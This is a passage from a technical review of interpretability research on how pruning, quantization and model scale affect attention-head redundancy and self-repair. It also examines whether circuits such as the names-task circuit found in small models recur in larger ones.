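The researchers also tested quantization, which saves memory by storing weights less precisely. They rounded the weights of selected retrieval heads to 4-bit numbers and left the rest of the model unchanged. The share of the damage that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest Pythia model to 91% in the largest, though not steadily. In OPT, it rose from 41% at 125 million parameters to 98% at 6.7 billion.

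Despite these results, larger models may still lose less when engineers compress the whole model. Suppose removing half the weights takes away 1 point of direct contribution to some task in a small model, which repairs 80% of the loss, while a large model loses 0.2 points and repairs 30%. The small model ends up 0.2 points worse and the large one 0.14, so the large model loses less overall even though it repairs a smaller share. Gupta and colleagues describe compression as hurting more with scale, but their experiments support this only for comparable damage to the heads used in one task.

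### Removing half of the heads

Gupta and colleagues ran an experiment closer to ordinary pruning, in which they removed half of each model's heads. For the random condition, they used the first three random selections that included no more than five of the ten strongest retrieval heads. For the targeted condition, they searched up to 200,000 random selections and kept the three that included the most of those ten. They rejected any selection that included a head that suppresses the correct name.

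In the targeted condition, the models repaired some of the damage at every size, but repair shrank as the models grew. In the random condition, repair varied around zero with no steady trend and was lower than in the targeted condition at every size. Zero repair means that the lead fell by as much as the removed heads had directly contributed. Removing half of the heads also removes possible backups and heads whose output later layers need, which could cancel any repair. The targeted selections removed just as many heads but probably took away more of the signal, which left more to repair.

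Pruning a random half of a model's heads has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of removing all ten heads in any particular group. The targeted condition is therefore very unlikely to arise by chance for any one ability, but a model has many abilities. If 10,000 of them each depended on a different group of ten heads, random pruning would remove the entire group for about ten of them. Average loss might hardly change if those ten abilities were rarely useful. Gupta and colleagues have not tested whether practical pruning methods cause such uneven damage.

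### Why the larger models repaired less

Gupta and colleagues propose two reasons. The first is that larger models have less suppression to release when the retrieval heads are removed. In the smallest Pythia model, the suppressing heads lowered the lead by about 1.1 points, or a quarter of its normal size. In the largest, they lowered it by only 0.2 points, or 5%.

Smaller models may need more suppression because their middle layers favour the correct name too strongly. In the four smaller models, the correct name's lead over the other name rose above its final value partway through the network and then fell, while in the two largest it was highest at the end. This overshoot and the amount of suppression broadly developed together during training, but the researchers did not intervene on either to test whether one caused the other. The overshoot also disappeared when they compared the correct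 name with the average of all other tokens instead of with the other name.

Suppression explains at most part of the trend. In the test that removed about 0.8 points, weaker suppression restored 0.58 points in the smallest model but almost nothing in the models with 1 and 1.4 billion parameters. In those two, other heads repaired the damage by contributing 1.11 and 0.75 points more, respectively. In the three largest models, this extra contribution was less than 0.1 points. The abrupt drop in repair therefore came mainly from a weaker net response by the other heads.

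The larger models still had useful backup heads. When the researchers kept the heads that had responded most positively fixed at their original output, the lead fell by 0.88 points instead of 0.58 in the largest model, and by 1.32 instead of 0.48 in the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

The number of heads needed to account for 90% of the positive response rose from one in the 1-billion-parameter model to 34 in the largest. Gupta and colleagues suggest that when more heads respond, some of their changes may partly cancel others, but they have not tested this. If so, a large model could have more backup heads than a small one and still repair less. All of these explanations are based on one kind of sentence, so they may not apply to other abilities.

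### Heads that could replace one another

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Does Not Mean Useful*, measured whether one head could do another's work if someone adjusted its strength. They call this conditional functional substitutability. For a given input, they remove head *i* and record how much the model's output probabilities change. They then multiply the output of another head *j* in the same layer by whatever factor best reduces this change. The score is

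*S* = 1 − (change with *i* removed and *j* adjusted) / (change with *i* removed)

If removing one head changes the output by 0.010 and adjusting a second head reduces that change to 0.006, the score is 0.4, because the adjustment undoes 40% of the change. The score depends on direction, because head *j* may replace head *i* better than *i* replaces *j*.

The researchers averaged the score of each head's best substitute in three model families. Larger models have more heads per layer to choose from, so the researchers also calculated the average when each head had only two possible substitutes. They then found the smallest share of heads that included a good enough substitute for every other head. Each cell gives the values for the smallest and largest models.

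| Family | Parameters | Best substitute | Best of two | Share needed to cover the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT (images) | 5.7 million to 304 million | 0.34 to 0.60 | 0.34 to 0.37 | 80% to 35% |
| BERT (text) | 4.4 million to 335 million | 0.01 to 0.18 | 0.01 to 0.07 | 100% to 94% |
| Qwen2.5 (text) | 1.5 billion to 14.8 billion | 0.27 to 0.44 | 0.16 to 0.27 | 95% to 70% |

Heads had better substitutes in larger models in all three families. In ViT, most of the improvement disappeared when the number of candidates was fixed, but in Qwen2.5 much of it remained. The number of heads without a good substitute can still grow while their share falls. In Qwen2.5, the number of heads needed to cover a layer rises from about 11 of 12 in the smallest model to about 28 of 40 in the largest.

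Chen and colleagues also trained small language models that differed only in width or only in depth. Doubling the width, which doubled the number of heads per layer from 9 to 18, raised the best-substitute score from 0.19 to 0.25. With two candidate substitutes, the score rose only from 0.11 to 0.13. Going from 12 to 18 layers improved the model's predictions but left the score almost unchanged. Dividing the same layer into 24 small heads instead of 6 large ones raised the score from 0.20 to 0.26 without adding parameters, so size is not the only influence, though the model with 24 heads predicted text very slightly worse.

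These findings are compatible with the weaker repair in larger Pythia models, because Chen and colleagues measured how well another head could replace a removed one with the best possible adjustment, while Gupta and colleagues measured how well the model compensated without help. Pruning also removes the same heads for every input, but the best substitute for a head often changes between inputs. In a vision model, the substitute that was most often best for a given head was typically best for only 31% of the images. Two heads may also need the same substitute, so a model that could lose either one might not be able to lose both. The language-model results are based on only 32 passages.

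### Redundant for which purpose?

Whether a layer looks removable or essential can depend on the test. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, removed seven or nine layers from three models with 8 billion parameters each. They chose the layers in two ways: to keep perplexity low on web text, or to preserve the model's preference for correct answers to commonsense questions. The first method mostly removed neighbouring layers from the middle and later parts of the network, while the second removed more widely spread layers.

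The measure used to choose which layers to remove had an enormous effect on perplexity but a small one on question answering. In one comparison, nine layers were removed from Qwen3 8B after each layer was tested separately. Choosing layers by perplexity gave an average perplexity of 32 and an accuracy of 54.7%, while choosing them by commonsense answers gave about 54,000 and 53.3%. Two pruned models can therefore answer multiple-choice questions about equally well even if one can barely predict ordinary text.

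Kim and colleagues changed the text and the objective together, so they could not tell which mattered more. Moumen and colleagues found that nearly the same layers could be removed for written and spoken input, but they measured similarity between layers the same way in both cases. This suggests that the objective may matter more than the kind of input.

A head that is redundant on a benchmark may still contribute to abilities that the benchmark does not measure. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) trained an on-off switch for every head to find those that a model could lose without doing worse on Wikipedia text. GPT-2 XL could lose 729 of its 1,200 heads, and its perplexity on other text from the same benchmark improved from 10.08 to 9.16. Removing 729 random heads raised perplexity to 146.82.

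The same pruning greatly reduced the model's ability to repeat its training data. Given the first 32 tokens of each passage, GPT-2 XL could complete 5,540 memorized passages exactly before pruning, but only 473 afterwards. One wrong token among the next 32 counts as a failure, so a model that gets each token right 93% of the time would complete only about 10% of such passages. A modest loss of accuracy per token could therefore explain much of the drop. Even so, the removed heads had contributed something that the Wikipedia benchmark did not measure.

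When Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro repeated the search by testing how well models predicted the last word of a passage, they found a different set of redundant heads. Their results also allow a comparison of width between the Pythia models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. On Wikipedia text, the smaller model could lose 396 of its 1,024 heads and the larger 374. On the last-word test, the numbers were 249 and 244. The wider model had no more removable heads on either test, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

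The evidence is mixed on whether pruning damages rare abilities first. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare features before and after pruning individual weights in three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Rarely active features survived much better than frequently active ones. However, a feature can remain detectable even if the model no longer uses it correctly. To find out whether rare abilities survive pruning better in larger models, researchers would have to prune models of several sizes and test those abilities directly.

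## Whether circuits found in small models reappear in large ones

Researchers usually work out a circuit in a small model, where testing every head is practical, and hope that the explanation also holds in larger ones. A larger model might match the small one in the steps it follows, the kinds of heads it uses for those steps, or roughly how many heads it uses. If it followed the same steps with 200 heads instead of 26, the circuit would be just as easy to outline but much harder to analyze head by head. On simple tasks, there is fairly good evidence that the steps recur. The evidence about the number of heads is contradictory, partly because researchers count heads in different ways.

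### Two circuits used as test cases

Much of the evidence comes from the names task, in which the model should answer "Mary" instead of repeating "John". Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced this ability in GPT-2 small to 26 attention heads, which work in three steps. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. Inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the sentence. There, it steers a third group, the name movers, away from "John", so they copy the other name.

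The other test case is the pair of heads that completed "Dursley" in the toy model. The first, called a previous-token head, records which token came before each one, and the second is called an induction head. Researchers can test the pair on random tokens, so the model needs no knowledge of language. The two circuits overlap because induction heads can also help detect the repeated name.

### From GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium

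An early test of transfer went up only one model size, from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) searched the larger model for the names circuit and found every kind of head that Wang and colleagues had described in the smaller one.

Negative name movers, a kind of attention head, have different roles in GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. In GPT-2 small, they attend to all the names and lower their scores, perhaps to keep the model from being too confident. The corresponding head in GPT-2 medium attends only to the repeated name, which is the wrong answer, and lowers its score. This head contributed more to the correct name's lead than any other. Someone who had studied only GPT-2 small would have expected it to hurt performance.

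Merullo and colleagues then used the circuit to predict how the larger model would behave on another task. Each prompt describes three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. GPT-2 medium always named one of the three colours but was right only 49.6% of the time. Of the 32 most important heads for this task, 25 were also important for the names task. The inhibition heads were also active, but they spread their signal over all the colours instead of suppressing only the wrong ones.

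If the circuit works as described, making three inhibition heads and the negative name mover attend only to the two wrong colours should fix the errors. When the researchers did this, accuracy rose to 93.7% with no new mistakes. The intervention used the right answer, so this doesn't show a gain in ability. Changing the negative name mover alone raised accuracy to 78.1%, which is unsurprising because it lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Changing only the inhibition heads was more informative, because accuracy rose to 81.5% and the name movers paid less attention to the wrong colours, as expected from the names circuit.

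### The names circuit across Pythia models

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits through training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Besides the names task, they tested whether models choose the right pronoun for a name, make verbs agree with their subjects, and complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. They used an automated search to estimate the importance of each connection between heads and MLPs, then kept the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

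The steps of the names circuit recurred in every model with at least 160 million parameters. The 70-million-parameter model never learned the task. For each step, the researchers measured how much of the relevant effect passed through the expected heads. The share was above 70% for the last step, which the name movers and copy-suppression heads carry out, and generally above half for the other steps. All of the shares stayed fairly stable once the circuit had formed.

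The individual heads were much less stable. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion training tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion, while other heads took over its function. If heads can change roles within a single model, there is little reason to expect a particular head in a small model to have a counterpart in a large one. The kinds of heads also varied slightly. The larger models used duplicate-token heads, which attend from a repeated word to its earlier occurrence, but the 160-million-parameter model did not.

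Larger models also had larger circuits, though a larger circuit can still be a smaller share of the model. The correlation between model size and the number of heads and MLPs in the circuit was 0.9 for the years task, 0.72 for both the names and verb agreement tasks, and 0.6 for the pronouns task. With only six models in this range, a correlation below about 0.8 could easily be due to chance, so the trend is convincing only for the years task.

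All four tasks are easy enough for small models, and all the models come from one family. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow several solutions, and models of different sizes might then use different ones.

### Which properties should carry over

The Pythia results suggest that some properties of a circuit are more likely to recur than others. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) lists five properties that researchers could compare between models: what a component does, when it develops in training, which layer it is in, how it interacts with other components, and which region of the space of possible weights it occupies.

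Trott tested two of these, timing and position, on previous-token heads in Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using nine versions of each size trained from different random starting weights. In all of them, the heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. Their position varied much more. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 in some versions and layer 4 in others. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect the same number to recur.

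The heads appeared slightly earlier in larger models and attended more strongly to the previous token. However, Trott tracked the strongest such head in each model, and a larger model has more heads to choose from. The study also measured only where heads attend, so it does not show that the models use them in the same way.

Trott argues that a mechanism is most likely to recur if it works directly with sequences of tokens and clearly helps predict the next one. Induction heads fit this description. They occur in models of many sizes, develop at similar times, depend on previous-token heads and tend to be at similar relative depths. A circuit that combines several steps is less likely to recur. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compares three models of about 1 billion parameters with different designs. Induction and previous-token heads formed in the first 0.3–2% of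 training in all three, but the circuits for tasks that combine simpler operations differed, so circuits can fail to transfer even between models of similar size.

The number of heads is not among Trott's five properties, and nothing in this argument implies that it should stay the same.

### Circuit analysis in a model with 70 billion parameters

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) applied methods developed on small models to the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. They studied how the model answers multiple-choice questions, in particular how it finds the letter of the right answer.

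The methods still worked on Chinchilla. Of its 5,120 heads and 80 MLPs, 32 heads and 13 MLPs accounted for 80% of the positive direct contributions to the correct letter. When the researchers replaced the outputs of these 45 components with their outputs on a question with a different answer, the model recovered almost all of its performance on the new answer. The 32 heads aren't comparable to the 26 in GPT-2 small's names circuit, because the 26 include heads at every step of that circuit, while the 32 are only those that contribute directly to the answer.

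Working out what the heads compute was harder. Some of them attend to the letter of the correct answer and copy it. On ordinary questions, Lieberum and colleagues reduced the information these heads use to three dimensions without hurting performance, and those dimensions seemed to represent an item's place in a list. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, this explanation accounted for only part of what the heads did.

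The study could not test whether a small model's circuit reappears in a larger one, because the smaller Chinchilla models cannot reliably pick the letter of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. The 7-billion-parameter model chose the right letter 26% of the time, about as often as guessing would, while the 70-billion-parameter model did so 68% of the time. The smaller model's accuracy rose slightly, to 32%, when the researchers scored the text of each answer instead of its letter. They suggest that smaller models may fail because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, which would fit Huang and colleagues' finding that larger models learn rarer tasks.

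One sign of similarity between models of very different sizes comes from the colour task, where Merullo and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 medium that move information about the question to the end of the prompt. They named these heads content gatherers, after heads with a similar role in Chinchilla, a far larger model.

### How sharing values could concentrate a circuit

The number of heads in a circuit may depend on the design of a model's attention as well as on the model's size. An ordinary head computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for each token it can attend to. How well the query matches a token's key determines how much attention that token gets, and the value is the information the head copies from it. In grouped-query attention, which saves memory, several heads have their own queries but share one set of keys and values. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 query heads in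 each layer but only four sets of keys and values, so seven heads share each set. These seven heads can attend to different tokens, but they all copy from the same values, so removing those values disables all seven.

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compares Qwen2.5 models with Pythia models, in which every head has its own values, on the names task, induction on random tokens, and factual recall, such as completing "The capital of France is". For each task, Venkatesh removed heads in order of importance until the model had lost 80% of its performance. The last two columns give the results for all the facts each model knew and for a smaller set that every model in the family knew.

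| Model | Query heads per layer | Sets of values per layer | Names task | Induction | Facts each model knew | Facts all models knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 12 | 5 | over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 16 | 16 | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 32 | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

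The smallest Pythia model could not do the induction task, so its entry for that task is meaningless. In every other comparison, the Qwen models needed fewer removals, even when they were larger. Venkatesh concludes that attention design is a better predictor than model size of how concentrated a circuit is, and that large models with grouped-query attention may be easier to study than researchers assume.

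Much of the difference comes from how removals are counted. One removal in a Qwen model disables a group of six or seven query heads, while one removal in Pythia disables a single head. On the names task, the Qwen models therefore lost six or seven query heads and the Pythia models two to five. For induction, the Qwen counts of 2, 6 and 6 could represent as many as 14, 36 and 42 query heads, compared with 22 and 28 in Pythia. The Qwen models also have far fewer sets of values to remove. The six sets removed from Qwen2.5-7B are about 5% of its 112, while the 28 heads removed from Pythia-6.9B are about 3% of its 1,024, so Pythia's induction circuit is more concentrated by that measure.

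The difference in factual recall is too large for this to explain, at least for the facts that all models in a family knew. But the Pythia results depend heavily on which facts the test includes. Pythia-6.9B needed 93 removals on the shared facts and only four on its own larger set. In the smallest Pythia model, 135 removals is nearly all of its 144 heads.

### Circuit damage or general failure

In Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, the most important heads for both the names task and factual recall are in the first layer. Every later layer depends on the first, so removing part of it could disrupt almost anything the model does, as in the Chinchilla model that McGrath and colleagues tested.

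Several details point to a general failure. In each of the two models, the removals that ruined the names task and factual recall disabled the same set of values, although the tasks have little in common. As a control, Venkatesh removed randomly chosen heads from the middle layers, which did no damage. A better control would remove another set of values from the first layer and measure how well the model still predicts ordinary text. A general failure would also explain why the same head in Qwen matters most for both easy and hard facts, which Venkatesh takes as evidence that the model's circuits are stable.

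The effect on the names task is harder to interpret. In Qwen2.5-7B, the correct name's lead fell from 0.79 to 0.08, as it might if the model could no longer tell the names apart. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it fell from 1.37 to −1.03, so the model still used the names but preferred the wrong one. The removal may have disabled the inhibition step, or a badly damaged model may favour "John" because the name appears twice.

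Qwen2.5-0.5B gives better evidence of concentration. Its most important heads for the names task are in the last layer, so removing them cannot disrupt later layers, and removing just one reversed the model's preference.

For factual recall, however, the number of head removals needed to break this model is eight in the paper's text but one in its table. The text may be right. Removing every head in two layers, including the layer with the most important head, left an accuracy of 12.7%. The model apparently started at about 54%, so accuracy fell by 77%, and it is hard to see how removing one head could have caused a fall of 80%. The discrepancy matters because Venkatesh describes an abrupt change between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, above which factual recall depends on a single head. If the table is right, this model also depends on a single head, and only the location of that head changes.

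The two families also differ in training data, tokenization and training methods, and Venkatesh tested factual recall with differently worded prompts. Venkatesh acknowledges that isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would require training matched models with and without it. Until someone does this, the paper supports the narrower point that comparisons across sizes should keep the type of attention fixed and count the same kind of unit in every model.

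### Predicting a larger model's circuit

If circuits carry over, the important components of a small model should help predict those of a large one. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*. They learned a map from the importance of each head and MLP in a small model to the importance of those in a larger model of the same family. They trained the map by intervening on the larger model, and in some tests they excluded the test task from training.

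To score a predicted circuit, they kept its components working normally, gave the rest the activity from an altered prompt, and measured how much of the model's performance remained. They repeated this for circuits of different sizes and combined the results into one score, which can exceed 1 if the chosen components do better without interference from the others. The table gives the best scores on a multiple-choice task, next to those of circuits found directly in the larger model. The last column gives the ratio of the two scores after subtracting the random score from each.

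| Small to large model | Random map | Learned map | Found directly | Reported recovery | Recovery above random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 1B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 103% | 105% |
| Llama-3 1B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| Llama-3 3B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 45% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 33% | 14% |
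| Qwen2.5 1.5B to 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 29% | 6% |

The reported recovery overstates transfer in Qwen2.5, because a random map already gets about a quarter of the direct score. The success in the first row is also weak evidence that the circuit recurs, because the direct search scored only 0.28 on the names task in the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, barely above random.

The learned map did contain information, since performance fell on every task when the researchers shuffled the small model's importance scores, in some cases to the random level. Poor performance by the map does not prove that two models use different circuits, because the map may have been too simple or trained on too few tasks. But Qwen2.5 models use grouped-query attention, so even if this design concentrates circuits, it does not seem to make them easy to predict from a smaller model.

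Comparing circuits by the connections they share is also difficult, because the overlap is limited even within one model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) varied the wording, subject or complexity of a task and searched for a new circuit each time. It then compared the most important 5% of connections in each pair of circuits, dividing the number they shared by the number that appeared in either. The average overlap was between 0.30 and 0.66. Circuits from two models of different sizes with an overlap of 0.5 might therefore be as similar as circuits for two versions of the same task in one model.

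*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports a higher overlap, 0.67 to 0.82, between Llama models with 7 and 70 billion parameters. This figure is not directly comparable because the method first pairs features whose activity is correlated, which makes a high overlap more likely, and then counts their shared connections.

### The same computation without the same heads

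Small and large models could share a computation even if their heads don't match. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) looked for small sets of directions that carry the names task in six models, from GPT-2 small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Schiffman notes that tracing the circuit head by head has not worked well in larger models.

In every model, the task depended on directions at the repeated name in an earlier layer and at the last token in a later layer. Between 6 and 51 dimensions in total were enough to perform the task. Reversing the activity along the chosen directions at either place made the model prefer the wrong name. This broadly matches the original circuit, in which information about the repeated name moves to the end of the sentence.

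Schiffman also fitted a linear rule that predicts how the activity at the last token changes when the activity at the repeated name changes. A model's own rule explained 77% of the change on average. A rule fitted to another model explained 60% once the two models' activity had been aligned, and none when the alignment was scrambled. This is the strongest evidence that the computation itself recurs over a wide range of sizes, though only at a coarse level, because the rule describes what information passes between the two tokens and many different arrangements of heads could carry it.

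Disrupting the task took between 16 and 143 dimensions, more than performing it did, so the models seem to carry some of the information redundantly. In a separate experiment on small transformers trained to do modular addition, the number of dimensions involved grew from about 15 to 50 when training continued with weight decay, while the number needed to do the task stayed about the same. Without further weight decay, the representation stayed compact. If language models behave similarly, the measured size of a circuit may depend on training time and settings as well as model size.

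### Circuit tracing in production models

Newer methods trace connections between features instead of attention heads. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues replaced a model's MLPs with a more interpretable substitute and drew a graph of how the substitute's features lead to a particular answer. They developed the method on an 18-layer language model, then applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic production model near the frontier at the time.

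Other groups have since used the method on small open models. In a joint review by researchers from several organisations, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that these replications reproduced many of the original findings, but that the behaviours and mechanisms were often less "exciting" than those in Haiku. Anthropic describes using the tools to study multi-step reasoning in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, so some of the same types of behaviour can be traced at both scales. These are not controlled comparisons, because the models differ in much more than size.

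One result suggests that circuits for the same task can change with scale. When asked for the opposite of "small" in different languages, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the same core features for smallness and oppositeness, then translates the result. Anthropic found that Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model does. A small model might therefore use more separate circuits for English and French where a larger one shares them. An explanation based on the small model would then be wrong about the steps the larger model takes, even if both gave the same answers.

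The tools can also create apparent differences. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen give addition as an example. Earlier research found that models represent numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometry, but the feature graphs show something closer to a lookup table, with separate features for different combinations of numbers. Each graph also covers only one prompt, such as adding 57 and 39, so it doesn't show how the model adds in general. To compare a small model with a large one, researchers would need to apply the same method to both, on many prompts, and check that the substitute reproduces each model about equally well.
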